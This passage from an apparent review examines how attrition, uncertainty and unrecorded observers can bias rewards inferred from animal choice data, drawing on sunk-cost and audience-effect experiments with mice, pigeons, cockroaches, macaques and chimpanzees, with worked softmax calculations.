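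Another objection is that the model has sensitivity to time built in. The quitting threshold falls by a second for every second waited, and a longer trial gives W more time to drift far above it. When Redish and colleagues removed both the fall in the threshold and all upward drift, the effect disappeared. However, the threshold in the original model is 10 seconds whenever 10 seconds remain, regardless of the time already waited. Removing upward drift also stops W from rising in the surviving trials, which is part of the selection.

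The disagreement is partly about definitions. Redish and colleagues define sensitivity to sunk costs as a commitment that grows with the time spent, and the simulated animal meets that definition. The question for IRL is narrower. It is whether a different past would change the animal's choice if its present willingness and prospects stayed the same. In Ott and colleagues' model, a different past would not change the choice.

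The model matches individual animals poorly. Redish and colleagues estimated the noise in each animal's starting willingness from how sharply it separated good offers from bad ones. They also measured the size of its apparent sunk cost effect, and how steeply its chance of finishing, when it had only just entered, fell with the length of the wait. In all five comparisons with mouse and rat data, simulations with the same noise differed from the animals on at least one measure. For the mice, the simulated effect was about the right size, but the steepness was badly wrong.

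The simple model is therefore incomplete, as Ott and colleagues had said it might be. A model with other kinds of variation could fit better. For example, the simulations used a single limit of 18 seconds, but real animals had different limits for different flavours. The poor fit is not evidence that past waiting caused the animals to stay.

Several other findings fit both accounts. The effect is strongest while the time left exceeds the animal's usual limit for that food, and it mostly disappears once the time left falls below that limit. Redish and colleagues see this as reluctance to correct a mistaken acceptance, but their own simulations of the attrition model show the same pattern. They also report that the effect was smaller in rats that knew each site's delay in advance. Those rats made more consistent choices, which suggests that their willingness to wait varied less and that attrition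 therefore had less effect.

People showed no sunk-cost effect when they had to watch for a subtle visual change during the wait. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish, 2021) reports that these people also quit less often. Ott and colleagues put their quit rate at under 4% even for poor offers, so there was little attrition. Similarly, rats in a version of the task without an offer zone showed no effect for the first few seconds. Redish and colleagues suggest that the rats had not yet committed themselves, but the rats also did not quit during those seconds.

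Each account needs an extra assumption to predict the offer-zone result. In the attrition model, the assumption is that willingness starts to drift only when the animal enters the wait zone. Redish and colleagues assume that an animal starts to count costs only after committing itself. It is also unclear why animals linger in the offer zone, since the countdown does not run there and, as Ott and colleagues point out, lingering does not improve their decisions.

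The pattern Sweis and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence for a sunk cost effect, but it does not rule one out. Ott and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the question, in which the experimenter replaces the remaining delay with a new random one at a random moment during the wait. In their simulations, this made the apparent effect disappear for the ordinary animal but not for one whose willingness to wait grew by a second for every second waited.

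The test works only if a mouse's earlier willingness to stay no longer affects its behaviour after the new offer. A mouse that stayed because it was unusually hungry will still be hungry after the offer changes, and the trials in which it was less hungry will still be missing from the data.

### Mice and a rising price

Schneider, Ballintyn and colleagues (2021), in *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, used a similar analysis on ten thirsty mice with a choice of two levers. One lever gave 3 microlitres of water for a fixed number of presses, either 6 or 12. The other gave 6 or 15 microlitres, but its requirement started at 2 presses and rose by one after each reward.

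A mouse that wants the most water per press should use the rising lever until both levers give the same amount per press. If the large drink is 6 microlitres and the fixed lever needs 6 presses, this happens when the rising lever needs 12. Schneider and colleagues calculated that in this case the mouse should take 10 large drinks before switching. If the large drink is 15 microlitres and the fixed lever needs 12 presses, it should take 58.

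The mice began with the rising lever and switched as its requirement increased. Their average scores were between 83% and 92% of the best possible, depending on the condition. These scores are weak evidence that the mice chose well, because in the condition where they scored 88%, a simulated mouse that chose levers at random scored 92%.

After switching, the mice kept going back to the rising lever and often completed long requirements there. With the same number of presses left, they were more likely to finish if they had already made more. The effect was significant in three of the four conditions. It was not significant (p = 0.08) in the condition where the large drink was smaller and the fixed lever required fewer presses. The mice also switched earliest in that condition, which left fewer long trials to analyse.

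Attrition is at least as serious a problem here as in Restaurant Row. When two mice each have 10 presses left, one that has made 5 is in a 15-press trial and one that has made 45 is in a 55-press trial. The requirement rises only after a reward, so a mouse reaches a 55-press trial only if it has completed every smaller requirement in that session. The 45-press group therefore over-represents persistent mice and days when mice were thirsty, as well as trials in which they were keen.

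Finishing may also have been the better choice by then. A mouse with 10 presses left before a 6-microlitre drink will get 0.6 microlitres per press, while the fixed lever yields 0.5 at best, so the mouse does better to finish even if starting the trial was a mistake. A mouse that changed levers partway through also heard a burst of white noise, meant as a punishment. Because Schneider and colleagues counted a trial as incomplete after a 10-second pause, some apparent exits may have been breaks for grooming or eating.

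### Pigeons and what they know

In an experiment by Navarro and Fantino (2005), described in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, most of the pigeons ignored an escape key. A bird that always escaped after 10 unrewarded pecks would have needed an average of 20 pecks per reward, not counting pecks at the escape key. A bird that never escaped would have needed 45, if the chances of the 40-, 80- and 160-peck requirements were 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Attrition cannot explain this persistence, because the birds that persisted abandoned almost no trials.

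This persistence ended when a colour change signalled that the short requirement had passed. The birds had still made the same 10 pecks, so if those pecks had been the reason for continuing, the birds should have continued after the signal too. More likely, without the signal the birds did not notice that the short requirement had passed, or had not learned what this implied.

In *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons*, Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012) also gave pigeons one key for persisting and another for escaping, and varied the average number of pecks each option required. Signals made their birds persist less often too.

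Uncertainty about the requirement does not explain every case. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, a review, describes pigeons that learned to make 30 pecks for food when a light was green and 10 when it was red. In the tests, a bird first made some of the 30 pecks, for example 10, and could then either make the remaining 20 or switch to red and make 10. The pigeons generally stayed with green. These tests give better evidence of a sunk cost effect than the waiting experiments do, because the experimenters decided how much work the bird did before it had a choice.

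The birds' training may still have mattered. Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016), in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, found that pigeons with no relevant experience of the keys did not prefer the one that required more work, although for two birds the researchers first had to increase the work required. After certain kinds of training, some of the birds did prefer it. They may have learned to expect more food from the key that required more work, in which case they were responding to a mistaken expectation and not to the work already done.

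Even when experimenters fix the size of the investment, selection can bias the results if subjects can decline to invest. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online to do mental arithmetic for "projects" that had a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success. Some projects needed a second problem. People were more willing to continue these than to begin a new project with the same difficulty and chance of success. But they could continue only projects they had already accepted, so the data on continuing leave out many of the moments when they were unwilling to do arithmetic.

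### When staying is a reasonable guess

*Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* (Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which an animal may be right to stay after a failure. A mouse pokes its nose into one of two ports to get water. Only one port is active at a time. Each poke in the active port produces water with a fixed probability, and may also make the other port active instead. The mouse gets no signal when the active port changes, so a poke without water could be bad luck or a sign that the port is no longer active. Another poke takes about half a second, while going to the other port takes about three seconds.

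The chance that a port is still active follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let r be the chance of water from an active port, s the chance that a poke there causes a switch, and p the probability that the port is active before a poke. If the poke produces no water, and any switch takes effect after it, the probability becomes

p′ = p(1 − r)(1 − s) / (1 − pr)

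After a reward, the probability is 1 − s. The values below are original calculations for the three settings that Vertechi and colleagues used.

| Setting | r | s | Still active after a reward | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.3 | 70% | 13% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% | 43% | 24% | 13% |

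Three failures in the hard setting leave the same 13% chance as one failure in the medium setting, so a mouse that leaves at a fixed level of doubt should tolerate two more failures in the hard setting. The mice tolerated 1.77 more on average. They tolerated 1.61 fewer in the easy setting than in the medium one. When a barrier raised the travel time from 1.86 to 2.69 seconds, they tolerated 0.42 more failures, as expected if leaving takes longer.

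The correct strategy is to ignore how many rewards a port has given, because a single reward is enough to show that the port was active, but the mice had to learn this. In the first three days of training, they tolerated more failures at a port that had given them more rewards on that visit. An observer could have mistaken this for attachment to a port where the mouse had already poked many times. By days 10 to 12, the number of earlier rewards no longer affected how many failures they tolerated.

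Willingness seems to have varied in this task too. A reward should reset the mouse's count of failures, so the failures before it should not matter. But in the hard setting, on visits with only one reward, the mice tolerated about 0.2 more failures after the reward for each failure before it. Vertechi and colleagues regard this as consistent with a reset, since a mouse that added up rewards and failures would have tolerated fewer. However, attrition would also produce a small increase, because a mouse still at the port after many failures was probably in a patient mood.

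### What the inferred reward inherits

These errors carry over to a reward inferred from the same data. For the invented mouse that is keen in half of its trials, with β = 1 and leaving worth 0, the value of staying is ln 99 = 4.60 when it is keen and ln 9 = 2.20 when it is reluctant. If a researcher pools all the trials, the mouse quits at a rate of 5.5% per second at the start of the wait, which implies a value of 2.84. After 15 seconds, the rate is 2.7% per second, which implies 3.57. The inferred value of staying rises by 0.73, although the true value is constant within every trial.

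If the researcher lets the reward depend on the time already waited, the fit will attribute this rise to the waiting itself. A real sunk cost effect could produce the same rise, so the fitted reward cannot show which account is correct.

A model that assumes one fixed willingness to wait still has this problem. If every offer is 30 seconds, the best single estimate of the mouse's chance of quitting is 3.4% per second, equivalent to a value of 3.34. The model then predicts that the mouse will finish 71% of the trials that have lasted 20 seconds, but the mouse actually finishes 83%. A researcher could mistake the difference for irrational persistence.

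Using only completed trials makes the problem worse. They contain no exits, so, as with the restrained animal, the data set no upper limit on the value of staying. They also overrepresent trials in which the mouse is keen. It is keen in half of the trials it starts, but in 62% of the 5-second trials it completes and 95% of the 30-second ones. A researcher using only these trials could conclude that the mouse wants a reward more when it has to wait longer for it.

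Uncertainty distorts the inferred reward in a similar way. A mouse in the hard foraging setting may poke several times at a port that has already run dry. If the model assumes the mouse knows which port is active, it can explain these pokes only as noise or as a liking for poking. But after two failed pokes the port still has a 24% chance of being active, so the next poke has about a 7% chance of producing water.

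## How observers change what animals do

A reward model can omit an observer as easily as an exit. How much this matters depends on how strongly observers change behaviour and in which direction.

A companion can affect an animal by competing for its food or showing it how a task works. Markus (1978) uses the term "mere presence" for the effect that remains when the companion gives the animal no chance to imitate or compete, does not control the rewards, and cannot judge the performance or provide useful information. Animal researchers usually try to approximate this with a passive spectator, which they contrast with coaction, where the companion also performs the task. Usage varies, and *Social signalling as a framework for second-person neuroscience*, a review of research on people, uses "audience effect" only for the effect of being watched and calls the general effect of company "social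 facilitation".

### Zajonc's theory and the cockroaches

By the 1960s, psychologists had found that company sometimes improved performance and sometimes harmed it. Robert Zajonc proposed an explanation in 1965. He suggested that the presence of others raises an animal's general arousal, or drive, and that drive strengthens the dominant response, which Seitchik et al. (2016) describe as the most probable one in the animal's repertoire for the task. He built on an older formula from learning theory:

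E = f(H × D)

E is the tendency to make a response, H is the strength of the habit behind it, and D is drive. Because D multiplies every habit, more drive widens the gap between strong habits and weak ones, much as a higher β does in the softmax rule. An observer should therefore improve performance on an easy or well-practised task, where the dominant response is usually correct, and worsen it on a task the animal is still learning, where the dominant response is often wrong.

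The theory is about dominant responses, and a task's difficulty is only a rough guide to which response is dominant. In *Social enhancement and impairment of performance in the cockroach*, Zajonc, Heingartner and Herman (1969) wrote that a critical test would require knowing the order of an animal's response tendencies in advance, and that nobody had done this with animals. Without that knowledge, a researcher can explain almost any result by deciding afterwards that the dominant response was right or wrong.

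Zajonc and colleagues set up a situation in which the dominant response was fairly obvious, because cockroaches run from bright light. In a straight runway with a light at the start and a dark box at the end, running from the light leads directly to the goal. In a maze, the cockroach can also take wrong turns. They timed 72 cockroaches that ran alone, with a partner or past an audience of other cockroaches. The audience appeared to make the cockroaches faster in the runway and slower in the maze, as the theory predicted.

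Fifty years later, Halfmann et al. (2020), in *Replicating Roaches*, pointed out that the original report never tested this pattern statistically for the audience alone. Zajonc and colleagues had combined the audience and partner groups, and the key comparison used 40 animals. Halfmann et al. rebuilt the apparatus and tested 120 cockroaches of a different, slightly larger species. Each ran either alone or past 40 others in boxes along the walls, with air holes that let the smell through.

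| Average time to reach the goal | Runway, alone | Runway, audience | Maze, alone | Maze, audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zajonc and colleagues | 63 s | 39 s | 221 s | 297 s |
| Halfmann et al. | about 20 s | about 134 s | about 80 s | about 195 s |

The second row is an original calculation from the averages that Halfmann et al. report for each task and audience condition. It uses their finding that the audience had almost the same effect in both tasks, slowing the cockroaches by nearly two minutes. The cockroaches that ran alone in the runway may already have been close to their top speed, which would have hidden any improvement from an audience, but that cannot explain why cockroaches with an audience were so much slower.

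Halfmann et al. think the audience may have been distracting enough to harm performance even on a simple task. The running times would look the same if some cockroaches stopped because they preferred to stay near the others, and so were not performing badly. The times also leave out any delay before a cockroach left the start box, because the clock started only then, and the experimenters restarted any trial in which it had not left within five minutes. They had planned to require eight successful trials from each animal, but so many performed poorly that they reduced this to two, and they still had to exclude 17 cockroaches. *Social enhancement and impairment of performance in the cockroach*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists this as the only replication. Another group published plans in 2019 for a larger one with the original species.

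The theory has better support in humans, though the effects are small. Halfmann et al. cite Bond and Titus's 1983 analysis of 241 studies, in which company improved performance on simple tasks by 0.32 standard deviations and reduced it on complex ones by 0.20. Halfmann et al. suspect that selective publication may have inflated these figures. It is also unclear whether company alone is enough. Cottrell, Wack and colleagues (1968) gave 45 students a recognition task in which stronger verbal habits competed with weaker ones. Two spectators strengthened the dominant responses, but two people who were present without watching did not.

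### A spectator compared with a co-performer

The clearest evidence of a passive audience effect in monkeys comes from Reynaud, Guedj and colleagues (2015). *Social Facilitation of Cognition in Rhesus Monkeys* tested seven adult rhesus macaques, living as two male-female pairs and a trio of females. A picture appeared on a touchscreen, and a monkey that touched it within 30 seconds received a few tiny pasta beads. If the monkey did nothing, the screen turned grey and it got no food.

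Each monkey worked in 15-minute sessions. It first alternated days alone with days beside an idle companion, then days alone with days beside a companion doing the same task. The two animals could see and hear each other but could not reach each other's screen or food. The companion could not help with the task, so the monkeys had nothing to learn by watching.

The monkeys touched a picture an average of 1.2 times a minute when alone, 2.7 times with a spectator and 2.8 times with a co-performer. That is about 18 rewards in a whole session alone and 40 with a spectator. Practice does not explain the difference, because the rates on days alone were much the same in both halves of the experiment. All seven monkeys responded more in both kinds of company. The monkey with the smallest proportional gain from a spectator went from 1.9 touches a minute to 2.6, while one of the trio went from 1.1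 to 4.2.

The spectator's effect was 1.4 standard deviations, about four times the typical effect in humans. Part of that gap may arise because Reynaud and colleagues averaged ten or more sessions for each monkey in most conditions, which reduces day-to-day noise and makes an effect look larger in standard deviations.

The task required hardly any cognition, although Reynaud and colleagues call the effect a facilitation of cognition. The maximum rate was eight touches a minute, so the monkeys were working far below their limit even with another monkey present. The score combines how quickly a monkey touched each picture with how often it ignored one, and both depend on whether it felt like working. Like the mice that could choose not to pull a lever, these monkeys could opt out by doing nothing, and they seem to have opted out less when another monkey was beside them.

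Company may have raised the macaques' response rate, or isolation may have lowered it, since macaques are social animals and being alone was arguably the unusual condition. Both explanations fit the finding that gains were largest in the trio, who had lived together since birth, and smallest in the pair who were only neighbours. Reynaud and colleagues consider stress an unlikely explanation because levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, were similar with and without a spectator. However, they measured cortisol only in the trio, and a monkey can lose interest in a task without being stressed. The link with familiarity is also uncertain, because it rests on three groups and the closest companions were all female.

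Individual relationships mattered too. An assertive male responded more beside a co-performer than beside a spectator, while the lowest-ranking female of the trio did the reverse. Recording only whether another monkey was present would miss this difference.

The experiment does not test Zajonc's prediction that an audience impairs performance on hard tasks, since none of its tasks was hard. *Chimpanzees' working memory is not affected by the presence and activity of zoo visitors* (Frick, McEwen and Seed, 2025) cites relevant work on baboons by Huguet and colleagues. The baboons responded more slowly in a demanding attention task when other baboons were present, and the effect was stronger if the companion was dominant.

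### Six years of chimpanzees at touchscreens

Chimpanzees working in front of people showed the opposite of the pattern Zajonc predicted. In *Audience presence influences cognitive task performance in chimpanzees*, Lin, Muramatsu and Yamamoto (2024) analysed six years of records from six chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. The records covered more than 9,000 sessions, most with 50 to 90 trials.

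In every task, the chimpanzee had to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. The easiest task used consecutive numbers, such as 3, 4, 5. The second skipped some numbers. In the hardest, the other numbers disappeared behind patterned squares as soon as the chimpanzee touched the first, so it had to remember where they were. Average accuracy in the hardest task was about 17 percentage points lower than in the other two. A correct sequence earned a small piece of apple or a raisin.

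Lin and colleagues divided the human observers into experimenters who ran the equipment, familiar people who only watched, and strangers. The presence of onlookers other than the experimenters made no detectable difference in any task, but the number of people of each kind did. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the change in the odds of a correct answer with each additional person.

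| Task | Each extra experimenter | Each extra familiar onlooker | Each extra stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive numbers (easiest) | 5–11% lower | 1–9% lower | no detectable effect |
| Numbers with gaps | no detectable effect | 1–5% higher | no detectable effect |
| Hidden numbers (hardest) | 2–6% higher | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

These are changes in odds, so the changes in accuracy are smaller. By this report's calculation, a chimpanzee that scored 90% on the easiest task would score about 89% with one more experimenter and 86% with four more. A chimpanzee that scored 73% on the hardest task would score about 74% with one more and 76% with four more.

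The decline in the easiest task is difficult to reconcile with Zajonc's theory, though the improvement in the hardest task is less of a problem. After years of practice, a chimpanzee's most probable response might be the correct one even when the numbers were hidden, and being observed should then improve its performance. But the same reasoning predicts an even clearer improvement in the easiest task, where the chimpanzees did worse when observed.

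Lin and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that pressure from observers makes a reward seem more valuable when it takes more effort to earn, so observers would raise motivation in the hardest task but merely distract the chimpanzees in the easiest. The second is that observers add to the mental load, and that chimpanzees perform better under moderate stress, as they seem to do when they use more complex gestures in tense social situations. The third, drawn from research on how people perform under pressure, is that pressure disrupts tasks with a fixed, learned rule but can improve performance on more flexible ones. Only the first involves a change in what the food is worth to the animal, and the data do not support any one explanation over the others.

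Nobody assigned observers to sessions at random, so the number of people in the room could have varied with something else that affected performance. The analysis allowed for gradual change over the six years, differences between individuals and the version of the task. It did not group sessions from the same day, although a chimpanzee usually did five to ten a day and its mood and observers may have changed little between them. Treating these sessions as independent makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

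The experimenters were not passive observers in Markus's sense either, because they refilled the feeders, and between sessions they talked to the chimpanzees and gave them extra food. An additional experimenter could have meant more encouragement or treats. Mothers and offspring also sometimes worked at the same time in adjoining booths, and the models did not include the other chimpanzee's presence. There was no condition without people because someone always had to run the equipment.

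The chimpanzees could decline to enter the booth, so the records cover only the days they agreed to come. If a crowd deterred some of them from coming, the analysis would miss the crowd's largest effect. The institute also adjusted their regular meals so that they ate the same amount each day however well they did, which meant they lost little overall by performing poorly. Observers might have less effect on an animal that depends on a task for its food.

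Frick and colleagues found no audience effects at Edinburgh Zoo. Eight chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a grape in one of four boxes arranged in a grid. She sometimes then turned the grid by 90 or 180 degrees, and eight seconds later the chimpanzees had to choose the box with the grape. They did worse after larger rotations, but their accuracy did not detectably depend on whether visitors or other chimpanzees were present, how active the visitors were, or how close the other chimpanzees were.

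A statistical comparison favoured no effect by about 4.5 to 1 for visitors and 3.7 to 1 for other chimpanzees, but the alternative was an effect much larger than those in Kyoto. An approximate calculation made for this report from the published statistics gives a 95% interval for visitors from an 18% reduction in the odds of success to a 52% increase. Changes of 4% or 8% per person are well within this interval. Frick and colleagues had also planned to analyse the number of visitors, but the crowds were too small. Neither study detected an effect of strangers.

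Selection may also have affected the Edinburgh results. The chimpanzees could leave at any time, and the eight that completed the training were regular participants in research. Frick and colleagues suggest that these animals may be better at ignoring visitors than those that stay away. They also describe a study by Huskisson and colleagues in which Japanese macaques at another zoo responded faster but less accurately as visitor numbers grew, so measuring speed alone would have made the crowd appear to improve their performance.

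### The experimenter in the room

Many laboratory animals work in front of an experimenter. Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents* describes an experiment by Jeffrey Mogil's laboratory at McGill University that tested whether that person's presence affects how rodents respond to pain. An experimenter injected mice and rats in the ankle and then either stayed or quickly left the room. The researchers scored pain from the animals' facial expressions. Scores were about 40% lower with a man in the room than with a woman. Scores with a woman present were no different from those with the room empty.

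*Olfactory exposure to males, including men, causes stress and related analgesia* (Sorge, Martin and colleagues, 2014) reports that a man's scent alone could reduce the animals' grimacing. A T-shirt he had worn the night before had the same effect as his presence, and so did the scent of underarm secretions. Individual compounds could also reduce grimacing, with larger reductions at higher concentrations. When the researchers injected a stronger solution of formalin, an irritant, the animals had to see something as well as smell it before their response changed. Sorge and colleagues attribute the effect to stress, which can dull pain.

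Responding to a person's scent is quite different from responding to being watched. A person who has left the room can still affect the animal through scent, and a record of who was present during the trial would not show this. Nor does the milder response mean that the injection mattered less to the animal in general, since the same injection produced a stronger response when a woman was there.

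Researchers disagree about how long the effect lasts. In a statement from McGill University (2014), Mogil said that it fades, so a man can sit with the animals for a while before testing them. He also recommended that papers state the experimenter's gender. In a later experiment, *Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats* (2022), experimenters handled the rats for ten days before and during the tests, but male and female rats still responded differently to men throughout the 14-day study. Worn T-shirts produced inconsistent stress responses, perhaps because scent alone affects pain more reliably than other measures.

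### Signals that depend on who is listening

The observer was irrelevant to the task in the experiments described so far, but animals' signals are often meant for an observer. Lin and colleagues mention several examples among wild and captive primates. Chimpanzees change their food calls according to the rank of those nearby, and their mating gestures according to whether a dominant male is watching. Thomas langurs, a monkey species, keep giving alarm calls about a predator until every other member of the group has called back.

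The langurs show how omitting an audience from a model could make behaviour look excessive. If the model included only the caller and the predator, a langur that called for a long time would seem to be wasting effort or oddly attached to calling, and the length of its calling would vary for no visible reason. The listeners' replies explain both the long calling and the variation. Listeners who reply also influence the caller differently from a silent spectator beside a touchscreen, because each reply gives the caller new information about whether it needs to continue.

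### Do observers make animals persist?

None of these experiments shows that a passive observer makes an animal persist longer at an effortful act. The nearest test is a small one by Hamrick, Cogan and Woolam (1971), in *Social facilitation effects on runway and maze behavior in mice*. They trained 36 mice to run through a runway or a maze for sugar water. A third ran alone, a third beside a mirror, and a third past an audience of live mice. After ten days, they stopped providing the sugar water and gave each mouse three more trials a day for five days, so a mouse that kept running was spending effort for no reward.

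In the maze, the mice with an audience slowed down about as much as those on their own. The mirror group kept running faster, but the differences between the groups were not statistically reliable. In the runway, hardly any mice slowed down, so an audience had little room to increase their persistence. With only six mice in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In unrewarded trials, the experimenter nudged the mouse to the end after 100 seconds, so the experiment could not measure how long a mouse would take to give up by itself.

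For several days during training, mice that ran past other mice were slower in the runway than the rest, apparently because of the audience. This is the reverse of what Zajonc predicted and resembles what Halfmann et al. later found in cockroaches.

The macaques in the experiment by Reynaud and colleagues worked more in company, but this is not quite persistence. Each reward took a single touch, so a monkey could not put effort into a trial and then give up. The result suggests that company makes a monkey more likely to begin a task, but it gives little indication of whether a capuchin tracking a target would have persisted longer within sight of its group.

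The presence of others may make an animal less patient. Zajonc and colleagues cite a 1967 experiment by Wheeler and Davis in which animals earned food only if they waited long enough before responding. The animals did worse when others were present. Zajonc and colleagues argued that the food made the animals inclined to respond, and that company strengthened this inclination. By the same reasoning, an observer should encourage a mouse to stay at a water spout if staying is its dominant response, and to leave sooner if leaving is.

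If a man's presence dulls pain, a rodent might also persist with a painful task for longer while he is there. The experiments on pain did not test this, because the rodents had no task to abandon and no way to avoid the injection.

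## What an unrecorded observer does to the inferred reward

An observer can enter a reward model in four places. Let o be 1 if another individual is watching the animal and 0 if not. The softmax rule and the first soft Bellman equation then become

P(a|s,o) = exp(β_o Q_o(s,a)) / Σ exp(β_o Q_o(s,a′)), summing over the actions in A(s,o)

Q_o(s,a) = r(s,a,o) + γ E_o[V_o(s′)]

The observer can change the reward for an act (r), how closely choice follows value (β), the outcomes the animal expects (E) or the list of available actions (A). The calculations in this section are original and use invented numbers, except where they draw on a named source.

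### Four routes and what they predict

The simplest way an observer could affect behaviour is by changing the reward for the act itself. An animal may find work more pleasant beside a companion, or less pleasant in front of a stranger. An observer could also change β. Arousal might raise it, in line with Zajonc's theory, and distraction might lower it.

Third, an observer can change the consequences the animal expects, for instance because a rival may take the food. If a rival ends the trial with probability q in each second and leaves the animal with nothing, the future term in the second equation becomes γ(1 − q)E[V]. The animal then behaves as if it had a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the effective discount factor is 0.81. A rival can also make an animal stay longer if leaving would mean giving up the food patch.

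Finally, an observer can change the choice set. It might block the way out, or give the animal someone to approach, groom or threaten.

To compare the routes, suppose an animal can make a correct response, make a wrong response or opt out. Each response carries an effort penalty of 1, and opting out is worth 0. In the easy task, the animal expects food worth 3 from the correct response and 1 from the wrong one. In the hard task, which it is still learning, it expects food worth 1 from the correct response and 2 from the wrong one. The rival in the table takes the food 10% of the time in the easy task, which is quick, and 50% in the hard task, which is slow. Accuracy is the share of responses that are correct.

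| Effect of the observer | Easy task: responds | Easy task: accuracy | Hard task: responds | Hard task: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observer (β = 1) | 89% | 88% | 79% | 27% |
| Adds 1 to the reward for any response | 96% | 88% | 91% | 27% |
| Raises β to 2 | 98% | 98% | 89% | 12% |
| Lowers β to 0.5 | 79% | 73% | 73% | 38% |
| May take the food | 86% | 86% | 62% | 38% |
| Blocks the exit | 100% | 88% | 100% | 27% |
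| Adds a companion to approach, worth 1 | 69% | 88% | 50% | 27% |

Only a higher β improves performance on the easy task and worsens it on the hard one, as Zajonc predicted. Accuracy stays the same if the observer adds to the reward for any response, blocks the exit or is a companion to approach, so a researcher who records only accuracy would miss these effects. The macaques touched more pictures beside a companion, which fits an added reward for responding, but their task had no wrong response that could help rule out the other explanations.

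A lower β and a rival move all four numbers in the same direction. If responding took no effort and the rival took half the food in both tasks, the rival's effect would be identical to halving β, because both would halve the product of β and each value. A barrier between the rival and the food could distinguish the two effects. With more experimenters present, the chimpanzees did slightly worse on the easiest task and slightly better on the hardest, which resembles the row for a lower β. But a lower β improves accuracy only if the animal tends to favour wrong responses, which seems unlikely after years of practice.

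### When the record leaves out the observer

Suppose β = 1 and persisting is worth −1 relative to quitting for an unwatched animal, which then persists 27% of the time. An observer adds 3 to the reward for persisting, so a watched animal values persisting at +2 relative to quitting and persists 88% of the time.

If an observer is always present but the model omits it, the researcher infers that persisting is worth +2. That is correct for a watched animal, but it leads the researcher to predict that an unwatched one will also persist 88% of the time. If an observer is present in half the trials, the animal persists 57.5% of the time on average, and the researcher infers ln(0.575/0.425), or about +0.30. The model then predicts 57.5% whether or not the animal is watched, which is more than twice the true figure for unwatched animals and far below the 88% for watched ones.

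| Share of trials with an observer | Average persistence | Inferred value of persisting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | −1.00 |
| 25% | 42% | −0.31 |
| 50% | 57% | +0.30 |
| 75% | 73% | +0.98 |
| 100% | 88% | +2.00 |

The inferred value of persisting changes sign when observers are present in about 38% of trials, so two laboratories could test the same animals on the same task and disagree about whether the animals like persisting.

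The outcome is different if the researcher fixes the reward in advance. Suppose an earlier test, without observers, showed that persisting is worth −1. In the mixed data, the animal then appears to choose the worse option 57% of the time. No positive β can produce this, so the best fit is β = 0, which means random choice. Each decision to persist looks like a loss of 1, although a watched animal gains 2 by persisting.

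An unrecorded observer can also create an apparent sunk cost effect through attrition, just as variation in a mouse's willingness to wait can. Suppose the animal faces the same choice every minute, and the observer is either present for the whole trial or absent for all of it. The average chance of continuing rises from 57% in the first minute to 74% in the second and 83% in the third, because trials without an observer tend to end earlier. The inferred value of continuing therefore rises from 0.30 to 1.03 and then 1.58.

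The estimate of +0.30 is lower than the average of the two true values, +0.5, because the animal in this example knows whether it has an observer and decides differently in each case, and the researcher then pools those decisions. If the animal did not know, and thought an observer equally likely to be there or not, it would average the values itself and persist 62% of the time. The researcher would then infer exactly +0.5. Models of several animals usually assume that each animal averages the values in this way, so they do not automatically correct for an observer that the animal can see and the researcher has not recorded.

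### Replacing a partner with a bottle

An experiment can isolate a social influence by removing the other animal and keeping everything else the same. Chang, Winecoff and Platt (2011), in *Vicarious reinforcement in rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, did this with two male macaques, the actors. Each actor sat in front of a screen with another male, his partner, diagonally opposite. Coloured shapes signalled whether juice would go to the actor, his partner, both or neither. Once the actor had learned the shapes, he chose between two of them by looking at one. The researchers paired the shapes so that his choice did not affect his own juice.

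When the actor could not get juice himself, he gave juice to his partner rather than to nobody in 82.5% of choices. When he got juice either way, he chose the shape that gave his partner none in 80.3% of choices. The researchers then replaced the partner with an empty chair, a working juice tube and a collecting bottle. The two rates fell to 54.7% and 48.3%, and neither differed reliably from chance. A preference for making juice flow therefore does not explain his earlier choices.

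The softmax rule turns these percentages into values. The table uses β = 1, and its last column shows the part of the value that depends on having a partner.

| Outcome compared | Value with a partner | Value with a bottle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice for the other, not for nobody | +1.55 | +0.19 | +1.36 |
| Juice for both, not for the actor alone | −1.41 | +0.07 | −1.47 |

A partner's juice has a positive value when the actor gets none and a negative value when the actor is also drinking, so a model that gives it a single fixed reward will fail in at least one of these settings. Changing β cannot reverse a preference either. Chang and colleagues suggest that sharing was less attractive when the actor was also drinking because rhesus macaques are naturally competitive, or because the actor was unsure how much juice the partner was getting. The actors also looked at their partners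 much less often in that setting.

The evidence comes from only two actors, in 13 control sessions and 64 sessions with a partner. The strength of the preferences also depended on the partner. Actors gave juice to a partner rather than to nobody in roughly 86% of choices if they could see him from their home cage, and 77% if they could not.

These choices measure the value of a partner's juice but not the value of being watched, because the partner was there whichever shape the actor chose and any general effect of his presence on the two options cancels out. The earlier training trials, where a single shape appeared and the actor had to look at a target to get the signalled outcome, are more informative about presence. Actors failed 47.6% of these trials with a partner and 15.5% with the bottle. Chang and colleagues suggest that the partner demanded attention, which a model could represent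 as a lower β.

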